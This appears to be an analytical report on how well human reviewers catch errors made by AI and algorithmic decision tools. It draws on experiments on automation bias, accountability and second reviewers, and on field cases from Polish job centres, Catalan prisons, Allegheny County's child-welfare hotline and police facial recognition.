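In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how reviewers respond to an AI system's confidence. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement, participants saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

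People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance. Some of this difference may be because those statements were easier. In a second experiment, participants judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it, which isolates the effect of seeing the estimate. When the AI put the chance of truth above 75 per cent, seeing the estimate cut the time people spent by about 7 seconds (the average was roughly 45 seconds per statement). When the AI's estimate was uncertain, seeing it made hardly any difference.

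A well-calibrated AI is less likely to be wrong about the statements where it is confident, so spending less time on them is not necessarily complacent. The reduced effort also seems to have done little harm. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it, and they departed from it mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

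People were more accurate than the AI alone when the AI was uncertain. At a 50 per cent chance, the AI alone would have been right half the time, while people were right about 62 per cent of the time. Across all the statements in the first experiment, losses where the AI was confident roughly cancelled out these gains. People with AI were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent. Giving people only the uncertain cases produced better accuracy than having them review every statement or using the AI alone.

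In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also predicted what would happen with better AI. They assumed people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it. With GPT-4o, they estimated that having people decide every case would reduce errors per 1,000 statements from 267 to 259. As in the worked example, it would increase errors with a stronger system, from 136 to 170 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that could search the web.

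These figures are predictions, and nobody has tested the newer model with participants. The researchers also examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The newer model's real error rate is therefore probably lower than the one they used, but it is hard to say how a corrected key would change the result for people working with it.

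### Where the reviewer knows something the AI does not

Radiologists make different mistakes from the fact-checkers, but the result is similar. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. But a radiologist and an AI system may both react to the same faint shadow. If the radiologist suspects a tumour and the AI's prediction agrees, the agreement is less informative than it seems, because the radiologist may be counting the same ambiguous evidence twice.

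The fact-checking paper compares how much weight the two groups gave to the AI and to their own information. If the two sources were independent, each should receive a weight of 1. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own information 0.87, while fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The radiologists undervalued the AI and the fact-checkers overvalued themselves, and both errors lead people to overrule the AI when it is right. Reviewers can still follow the AI when it is wrong, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, because even a small weight on its answer can decide a doubtful case.

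Extra information helps because it can raise the detection rate without a matching rise in false corrections. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer has good reason to overrule this prediction and no reason to change the others.

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the more accurate system from the start of this section handles housing benefit. It makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 4 of them concern applicants whose rent has changed since they filled in the form. A reviewer who has the new tenancy agreements corrects those 4, makes one mistaken change, and leaves the other decisions alone. The total falls from 10 errors to 7. The earlier reviewer also corrected 4 errors but raised the total to 15.9, because that reviewer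 had no information about which decisions to leave alone.

An AI's low confidence can identify questions that need review, but reviewers do not necessarily know more than the AI about those questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Help that showed people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

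Appeals have an advantage because the person who objects can supply facts the system never had. An official who approves recommendations by reading the same file the computer used is in a weaker position, much like the students in Zurich. The review is more likely to find something new if the official can telephone the applicant or examine the original documents.

An organisation may also be able to give the missing information to the AI. Web search raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the fact-checking task from 80.4 to 86.4 per cent, a larger improvement than reviewers achieved with either model. If the benefits office gave its system new tenancy agreements, the system might avoid those 4 errors, and the reviewer would need another source of information to improve on the rest.

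## Do orders to check, accountability or a second reviewer raise detection?

A legal duty to review affects reviewers through their employer, who may order them to check, hold them responsible for the result or assign a second person to the case. Experiments have tested each of these measures, and these studies are the closest equivalent to a review duty. But most participants were students or online workers who did a short task with all the evidence on one screen, and nobody lost a benefit or a job because of the participants' mistakes. Participants also had no backlog or monthly target, which give officials reasons to skip checks.

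### Telling people to check

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They did the same simplified flight task as in the 1999 study, steering while watching gauges and a map that they knew were always right. The computer aid did not report six events and gave six recommendations that the map or gauges contradicted.

Some students were told they could check the computer's recommendations, and others were told they must. A third group was told they must check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

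Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 36 per cent. Those ordered to check followed 3.31 (45 per cent detected), and those who also received the explanation followed 2.59 (57 per cent detected). The word "Verify" made no difference, and nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

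Skitka concluded that the order to check had no effect, while the explanation did. The first conclusion is a little strong, because only about 32 crews (single students or pairs) received each briefing and crews varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the order. The gap between the order and the explanation is also only about 0.4 standard deviations, so it is less certain than the gap between the explanation and the ordinary briefing.

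The explanation may have reduced only commission errors because a recommendation on the screen shows people when and what to check. When the computer does not report an event, nothing prompts them, so they have to keep looking at the gauges while they steer. Similarly, if a fraud detector flags some claims and passes the rest, training may help a caseworker with the flagged claims, but there is no obvious prompt to doubt the others. The word "Verify" had a different weakness, because it appeared beside both right and wrong recommendations and so did not indicate which ones needed attention.

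In an experiment with professional airline crews that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001, neither a briefing on automation bias nor a prompt to verify reduced the bias. Participants in the spacecraft life-support study were all told to cross-check, but still left some of the necessary readings unopened. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online module about teachers who review AI-assigned grades, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on newer AI.

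### Making people answer for the result

Telling people they will have to account for their performance might motivate them more than ordering them to check. Mosier and colleagues tried this with the pilots who received the false engine-fire message, and it did not significantly change their performance. Afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful.

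*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment with 181 participants. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked more and made fewer omission and commission errors. People held accountable for their speed or for how well they tracked the target did not improve in this way.

Accountability reduced errors only when it covered the errors themselves, which suggests that having to answer to someone doesn't make people more vigilant in general. It may have worked just by telling participants which of their tasks mattered most. Specific goals often raise effort, and participants doing several tasks at once might have checked more after being told "accuracy comes first", even with nobody to answer to. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group with that goal and no accountability.

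Either way, the result is a problem for many offices. A benefits agency may name an official as responsible for each decision but judge that official by the number of files closed. That official more closely resembles the participants who were accountable for speed, whose error detection did not improve.

People can also shift responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's account of the 1999 experiment, students who said the computer let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. There were only 39 students, and they answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Some reliance on the computer was sensible, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

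Wilkins writes in an Arizona State University thesis that most research on accountability concerns dealings between people, and surprisingly little concerns automation. Wilkins cites one further study, by Shah and Bliss in 2017, in which accountability raised performance. Neither that study nor the one from 2000 involved today's AI, whose mistakes are often much harder to see than a gauge in its red zone.

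### When correcting the AI takes more work

Many organisations make it harder to overrule a system than to agree with it, for example by requiring a form to reject a recommendation but only one click to approve it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's extraction from the table. The participant had to decide whether the figure was right. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

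Requiring participants to type a correction led them to flag fewer figures, so they caught fewer of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. They judged 68 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the other participants, and this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues scored seven of the ten tables, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them. With a more accurate AI, leaving correct answers unchanged would matter much more. But in an office where missed errors cause most of the harm, the same form could make things worse. The researchers also counted a flag as a success even if the participant then typed the wrong number, so the results may overstate how many errors reviewers would have corrected.

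A simple model shows how paperwork can suppress overrides. Suppose a reviewer must approve or reverse a yes-or-no decision and thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*. Getting the decision right is worth *v* to the reviewer, and overriding the AI costs *k* in extra work. Overriding gives the right answer with probability *p*, and approving gives it with probability 1 − *p*, so the reviewer overrides only when

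*p* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*v*)

If overriding the AI requires no paperwork, the reviewer does so whenever the AI seems more likely wrong than right. If it requires a form, and the burden of filling it in equals 40 per cent of the value of a right decision, the reviewer overrides only when at least 70 per cent sure the AI is wrong.

The form therefore removes overrides that the reviewer has doubts about. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the AI is wrong in 60. Approving them all leaves 60 errors, whereas overriding them all would have left 40. But if the reviewer is overconfident and the AI is wrong in only 45, the form reduces the errors from 55 to 45. The fact-checkers in the previous section were overconfident in this way, so some friction might have helped them.

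Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would accept more of an AI system's recommendations if they had to document and justify each rejection, but they did not test this. Defending a decision to a manager is much harder than typing a figure that is already visible in a table, so requiring a written justification might suppress more overrides than requiring a number does. It might also make reviewers look harder at the evidence, particularly if they have to justify approvals too. To avoid discouraging reviewers from flagging answers, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the flagged ones.

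Half of the participants in the same experiment could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent. The bonus had no clear effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may have been unable to do much better. They caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

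This may be why accountability worked in the flight task and money did not work here. Students rarely missed the events in the flight task when they worked without the computer, so anyone who paid more attention could expect to catch more. A reviewer who doesn't understand emissions accounting could study the table for a long time and still miss the errors. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones, roughly 55 seconds each.

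About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the sceptics among them accepted fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more correct ones but were still more accurate overall. Because the survey came first, noticing errors in the task could not have caused the scepticism. But the researchers did not change anyone's attitude, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. More than half of the scored figures were also wrong, so the task favoured anyone inclined to reject figures.

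### Two people watching one system

Adding a second reviewer should raise detection from 70 to 91 per cent if each reviewer finds 70 per cent of errors and the chance that one finds an error doesn't depend on whether the other does.

Skitka's student pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. The comparison was not entirely fair, because only one member of each pair could press the buttons, and the other had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Skitka also says that the parallel study of pilots had no one flying alone, so it cannot show whether a second pilot helped.

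One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. It is stronger when nobody can identify an individual's contribution, when the other person performs well and when their contributions duplicate each other. All three can hold when a competent colleague has already signed the form.

The psychologist Dietlind Cymek tested directly for social loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Working alone or with a partner, participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer of the automation's failures. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

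Reduced effort probably does not explain the whole loss. Suppose again that one person alone finds 70 per cent of failures. A 25 per cent reduction brings each partner down to 52.5 per cent, but together they would still find about 77 per cent if their misses were independent. Such a pair should beat a single person unless that person finds more than about 89 per cent alone. Unless solo performance was that high, the partners probably also tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect the pair's advantage.

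When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair then did better than one person. In both this experiment and the one from 2000, people found more errors when they expected someone to review their individual performance.

### Checking after someone else

In many organisations, a second reviewer looks at a case after the first has finished. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, studied this with a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images for rare targets on their own, and another 40 did so in pairs, one after the other.

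In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working in pairs showed no sign of loafing. They searched for longer and found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. In the other experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and searched for less time. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

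Second inspectors therefore saved some of their time without detecting less. A visible mark lets the second person settle an easy question quickly, and in this task it may also have helped them reject false alarms. Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews are less reassuring. In a simulated chemical plant, people who received a reliable colleague's verdicts checked far less and found fewer defects. They did not spend the saved time on their other task, so it is harder to argue that they were sensibly moving effort to where it was needed. Even so, the pair found more defects than one person alone.

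Evidence from real mammography is mixed. Among the studies Cymek cites, some found that a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected, one found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. One study compared second radiologists who knew the first one's opinion with second radiologists who did not. Detection was marginally higher when they did not know, but there were also slightly more false alarms.

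### Checking after a robot

Human reviewers usually check after a machine, and people may also put in less effort then. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student had uncovered.

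Half of the students worked alone. The others received pictures of boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were all correct for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 were left unmarked. Students who inspected after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

Both groups uncovered nearly all of every board, took their time and rated their effort as high. According to IMPO's *Robots make slackers out of their human colleagues, report suggests*, students working with the robot also felt just as responsible for the task. An employer who checked mouse movements, time spent or the reviewers' reports would have found nothing wrong. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

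The term "social loafing" may be misleading. Students working alone had to find every defect themselves, and about a quarter of the pictures had one, so they got plenty of practice. Students working with the robot saw no unmarked defects for three-quarters of the session. People often miss targets that have become rare, even when they work alone, so the students might have missed just as many with any reliable software that marked defects. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one of which mentioned robots, and people who volunteer to work with a robot may trust it more. Because the robot left only five defects unmarked, the result needs a larger replication, with random assignment.

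### The two-person rule

On this evidence, the EU AI Act's requirement that two people separately verify a remote biometric identification match looks more effective than a simple countersignature. How much more effective depends on how the police or other deployers apply it.

Suppose each officer rejects 70 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones, and either officer can stop a match. If they judge independently, together they will reject 91 per cent of the false matches, but also nearly 10 per cent of the true ones. Now suppose the second officer sees that a respected colleague has confirmed the match, checks less carefully, and rejects only 35 per cent of the false matches that the colleague let through. The pair's detection rate falls to about 80 per cent. If the second officer just countersigns, the rate is 70 per cent, the same as for one officer alone.

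The word "separately" is therefore important, and the experiments support reading it to mean that the second officer should not know the first one's answer. But even then their errors are not independent, because both officers look at the same blurred image and know that the system has proposed a match. If the suggestion inclines both of them to see a resemblance, a second officer adds less protection than a calculation that assumes independent errors would predict.

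The rule also covers only matches that the system proposes, so it can protect a person wrongly identified in a crowd but does nothing about people the system missed. Most of these experiments involved searching for defects or watching a process. Comparing two faces is a different skill, so the size of any effect may not carry over.

### Legal responsibility

None of these experiments made participants legally liable for missed errors or compared compulsory with voluntary review. The accountability studies are only a partial substitute for a test of legal liability, because their participants expected their performance to be evaluated, while a reviewer becomes liable only if somebody discovers the mistake, traces it to the review and makes a claim.

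Liability may also depend on whether the reviewer agreed with the AI. We can simplify the model of overrides by ignoring paperwork and assuming that the reviewer cares only about blame. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong approval, the reviewer will override only when more than 75 per cent sure that the AI is wrong. That threshold falls to 25 per cent if a wrong approval brings three times as much blame as a wrong override.

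A new liability rule could therefore raise the detection rate without making reviewers better at recognising mistakes. They would override more often, which would also produce more false corrections. For example, a radiologist who fears being sued over a missed cancer might recall more patients with doubtful scans. To tell more careful checking from more cautious overriding, an experiment on liability would need to record false corrections as well as detections, and vary the blame for missed errors and false corrections separately.

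## What has happened where human review was required?

Outside the laboratory, the override rate is often the only figure available on what human review has achieved. As earlier examples showed, a low rate can mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, and an override can correct an error or introduce one.

The override rate does put a ceiling on the detection rate. If reviewers change a share *r* of all decisions, then

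*r* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

False corrections can only add to *r*, the share of decisions that reviewers change, so the detection rate *h* cannot exceed *r*/*e*, where *e* is the AI error rate. If reviewers change 1 per cent of decisions, they have caught at most half of the errors when the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and at most a tenth when it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Calculating this limit requires a separate measurement of the AI error rate.

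Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. An agency might then be tempted to ask its reviewers for more overrides. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and managers expect reviewers to change 50. Even reviewers who correct all 20 errors would have to reverse 30 correct decisions to reach the target, leaving 30 errors instead of the original 20.

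### Poland's job-centre profiles

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program scored 24 answers, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, and most of them were offered no support. A counsellor took part in every decision and could change the result.

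According to ministry figures, counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a consistent figure of "just under 1 in 100". Nearly half of counsellors (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once, so the changes did not come from a small group. If the program put 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, counsellors would have corrected at most 12 per cent of its mistakes. But the 5 per cent is an assumption, and it is hard to say what a wrong profile would be, because the program scored people's "employment potential" and there was no separate measure of this to check the score against.

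Counsellors had reasons to leave a doubtful profile alone. To change one, they had to type a justification, and a warning on the screen reminded them that the system recorded every change, in records the ministry could inspect. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The burden of justifying changes resembles the model of paperwork in the previous section, in which extra work for overrides leads reviewers to approve decisions they doubt.

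The override rate also understates how much counsellors influenced the results. They chose how to phrase the questions and which of the program's fixed answers best matched what the person said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" for someone without an address. Some counsellors made sure homeless people were placed in the third profile regardless of the automatic score. A counsellor who had steered the answers would have little reason to change the profile afterwards.

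None of this amounts to checking the program. The ICO's guidance distinguishes entering data before a system decides from reviewing its decision, and the counsellors' interpretations may have introduced errors as well as avoided them. The ministry also told counsellors in its training materials that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Some overrides may therefore have reflected suspicion of the applicant rather than doubt about the software.

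### Catalonia's prison-risk ratings

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Staff rate the prisoner on up to 43 factors, such as drug use and criminal history, and a statistical formula turns the ratings into a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the level fits the prisoner. The result informs decisions about temporary leave and parole but does not determine them.

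Two press reports give different figures for how often staff disagree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, as saying that the validators' decision matches the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual's (2021) El País article, *RisCanvi*, reports Camps as saying that professionals change the result in only 1 per cent of cases. The statements can both be true, but together they suggest an override rate anywhere from about 1 to 5 per cent, and both are an official's remarks to journalists, unsupported by a published count.

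The two articles also misdescribe the same accuracy figure. They report that 77 per cent of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rated as medium or high risk went on to reoffend. The figure must instead be the share of *reoffenders* whom the tool had rated as medium or high risk, because AlgorithmWatch also reports that more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. If 110 of 1,000 prisoners reoffend, the tool flags 85 of them, or 77 per cent. It also flags 383 of the other 890, because it rated only 57 per cent of non-reoffenders as low risk. Of the 468 people flagged, 82 per cent do not reoffend, which is consistent with AlgorithmWatch's error rate.

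A later audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), counted only a high rating as a prediction of reoffending. It found that the full assessment had given a low or medium rating to 72 per cent of the people who went on to commit a violent offence, and a high rating to about 10 per cent of those who did not. Dribia mentions a reoffending rate of around 5 per cent across the outcomes it studied. At that rate, 1,000 assessments would include 36 missed reoffenders and 94 false alarms. Staff who changed 1 per cent of the ratings could have corrected at most 10 of these 130 errors, and staff who changed 5 per cent at most 50.

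That would be a harsh way to judge the validators, because a rating is a forecast. Someone who reoffends after a low rating may have given no sign of it when they were rated. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told Pascual that a high rating may lead to a shorter period of leave or an electronic tag. If the tag prevents an offence, the rating will look like a false alarm even though it was correct.

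Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items as the formula predict about as well as it does. If so, a validator who knows only those items has little basis for changing a rating, but prison staff may know more. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work by Portela and colleagues as showing that such assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method but can overrule the model. This supports letting validators disagree with the tool, but it does not show how many errors the Catalan validators have caught.

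In many cases, validators may have had no current rating to check. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported that, according to a study, about 80 per cent of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid risk assessment, although the protocol calls for a new one every six months.

Prisons elsewhere in Spain use an older ten-factor formula to help decide on temporary releases. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found that more than 200 provincial court decisions in 2024 cited the formula as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release. These citations don't show whether the judges tested the result against anything else.

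### Screeners who departed from wrong scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The tool marked a call as a "mandatory screen-in" if it scored the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home at 18 or higher. Despite the name, a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

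Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law.

When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated the most serious calls, those that should have carried the mandatory label, about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. An agency that relied on the score alone would have missed many of the children in these calls.

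The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers had picked the right calls to investigate. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But the workers also turned away roughly 40 per cent of the underestimated calls in that range, and the study cannot show what happened to those children because it has outcomes only for investigated families.

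Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that the tool wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all the calls it marked that way. Below the top scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions.

These percentages do not show whether review reduced total error. If one mandatory label in five was wrong, then of every 100 labels, workers would have rejected 9 wrong ones and about 25 right ones, or about 32 per cent of the right labels. If every rejection of a right label were a mistake, review would have done more harm than good. But the county did not expect workers to investigate every high-scoring family. The caller might have described something trivial, or another worker might have visited recently. The study can therefore show that workers responded to errors in the score,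 but it cannot give a false correction rate.

It also offers a rough comparison with people working alone. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent, and the share connected to a case already open rose from 19 to 23 per cent. Workers with a partly faulty tool seem to have been slightly better at choosing which calls to investigate than workers without one, although other things may have changed over the same period.

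De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they had experience screening calls without a score, and because they had the time and access to check the county's records, which contained the correct information where the tool had read a zero. It is unclear whether people who start the job after the tool arrives will do as well. This matters because every agency eventually replaces the staff who worked without the tool.

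Both Allegheny County and the Polish ministry made it harder to overrule the software than to agree with it. Allegheny's hotline workers still rejected 34 per cent of the mandatory labels, while Polish counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. The rates are not directly comparable because the labels covered only the highest-risk calls, but the gap is too large for the difficulty of overriding to fully explain the Polish figure. The hotline workers had a separate source of evidence and time to use it, while Polish counsellors had a questionnaire and a few minutes.

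### Judges and police officers

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study from Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Allegheny, workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. Reviewers may be more likely to catch the kinds of errors they worry about, so they can have a good overall detection rate and still miss many errors in one direction.

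Many American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges in several jurisdictions have often detained people despite recommendations to release them. They have also frequently made harsher decisions about Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss, the racial gap widened partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely.

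Green concludes that judges typically override the scores in harmful ways. The evidence for unequal treatment is strong, but the effect on accuracy is harder to establish. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains 30. If 7 of the 70 people released are later arrested, the tool was wrong about those 7. Nobody can observe what the 30 in jail would have done, so detention rates alone cannot show whether the overrides improved on the tool's advice. If 3 would have offended, the judge prevented 3 offences by jailing 27 people unnecessarily, but if 20 would have, the overrides were much better than the tool's advice.

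Police officers who check facial-recognition matches have trusted the system too readily. According to Green, researchers who observed live facial recognition in London found that officers, who were free to reject the matches, judged them to be correct three times as often as they were.

Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, in the first known case of its kind in the United States. An investigator could have prevented the arrest by properly comparing him with the image. One case cannot show how often investigators catch wrong matches, because the ones they correctly rejected did not make the news.

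The table grades the evidence by what it measures.

| Case | What the evidence counts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Decisions when the displayed score was right or wrong | Errors caught, but no usable false correction rate |
| Maryland sentencing | Judges' responses to wrong recommendations | Errors caught, by direction |
| London facial recognition | Officers' belief in matches against the matches' real accuracy | Errors missed |
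| Detroit arrest | One wrong match that investigators accepted | A single missed error, so no rate |
| Polish job centres | Profiles that counsellors changed | Overrides |
| American pretrial scores | Recommendations that judges overruled | Overrides |
| RisCanvi validators | An official's estimates of agreement | Overrides, without a published count |
| RisCanvi assessments | Whether prisoners had a valid assessment | Compliance only |
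| Spain's older prison formula | Court decisions that cite it | Influence only |

### How a duty can protect the system instead of the person

Green argues that ineffective review leaves errors in place and can also make a weak system acceptable, because an agency can answer every complaint about the software by pointing to the person who checks it. The Austrian employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics attacked the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

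Green sees the same problem in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reliance on judges' discretion in *Loomis*. The Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve one. Green concludes that agencies should improve or stop using any algorithm they would not trust without frequent overrides.

The argument against relying on human review goes too far for some systems. An algorithm can be accurate overall and still lack a fact that matters in one case, such as what a caller has just told the hotline. Allegheny County has defended its tool by saying its workers are willing to use their discretion, and the record of the software fault partly supports that defence. The argument is much stronger where the reviewer has no additional information or the system is wrong most of the time.

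Detroit's system was apparently of the second kind. The city's police chief said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If so, only 4 of every 100 matches were right. Few reviewers in any experiment have caught 95 per cent of errors, but a detective who did, and who rejected none of the right matches, would still pass on 4.8 wrong matches for every 4 right ones. More than half of the resulting suspects would be innocent of the crime under investigation.

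After the arrest, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

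The detective made a serious mistake, so blaming him was partly fair. But he had not chosen to buy the system or to use it in a city where many residents opposed it. Blame can also make future reviews worse. In Poland, counsellors who changed a profile left a written justification under their own name, but they could attribute a bad profile they had accepted to the computer. Fear of criticism therefore discouraged them from making the corrections that review was supposed to produce.

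A reviewer's presence can also reassure the public without making decisions safer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment. One follows the tool's plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Studies suggest that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They may assume that the doctor can catch mistakes, explain the plan or change it, even if the doctor can do none of these things.

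Greater public confidence may be useful when it leads people to accept a system that makes fewer errors than the alternative. Sele and Chugunova found a similar benefit when they let participants adjust a model's predictions. But that confidence should rest on the system's measured performance. A hospital that advertises its reviewing doctors without knowing what share of errors they catch is asking patients to trust an untested safeguard.

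Organisations can also meet a review duty with minimal resources. The Polish reform required job centres to conduct a new interview but did not improve their staffing. Each counsellor was then responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day, and because a human saw each of them, it could truthfully report that no profile was purely automatic.

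### What a duty can give people besides corrected errors

One can accept much of this and still want to keep review duties, because many offices would otherwise not have even an imperfect reviewer, and a duty at least gives someone the authority to disagree. In Allegheny, workers used that authority to spare 43 per cent of the wrongly marked families a visit. The county would have visited all of them if it had automatically investigated every call marked as mandatory. It had chosen to give its staff this discretion, but a legal duty could give the same power to reviewers whose managers would rather withhold it.

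Review can also create records that let outsiders examine a system. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault because the county had kept both the displayed scores and the workers' decisions, and was willing to disclose what had gone wrong. The Polish logs were less useful for this, because a record of which profiles counsellors changed can't show which of the profiles they accepted were wrong.

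The remaining argument for requiring human review is that it gives the person affected someone to appeal to. In-Mind lists the ability to contest a decision as a benefit that legislators overlook when they focus on reducing risk. An appeal can bring in new facts, so it can help even when reviewers are no better than the system at judging the original file.

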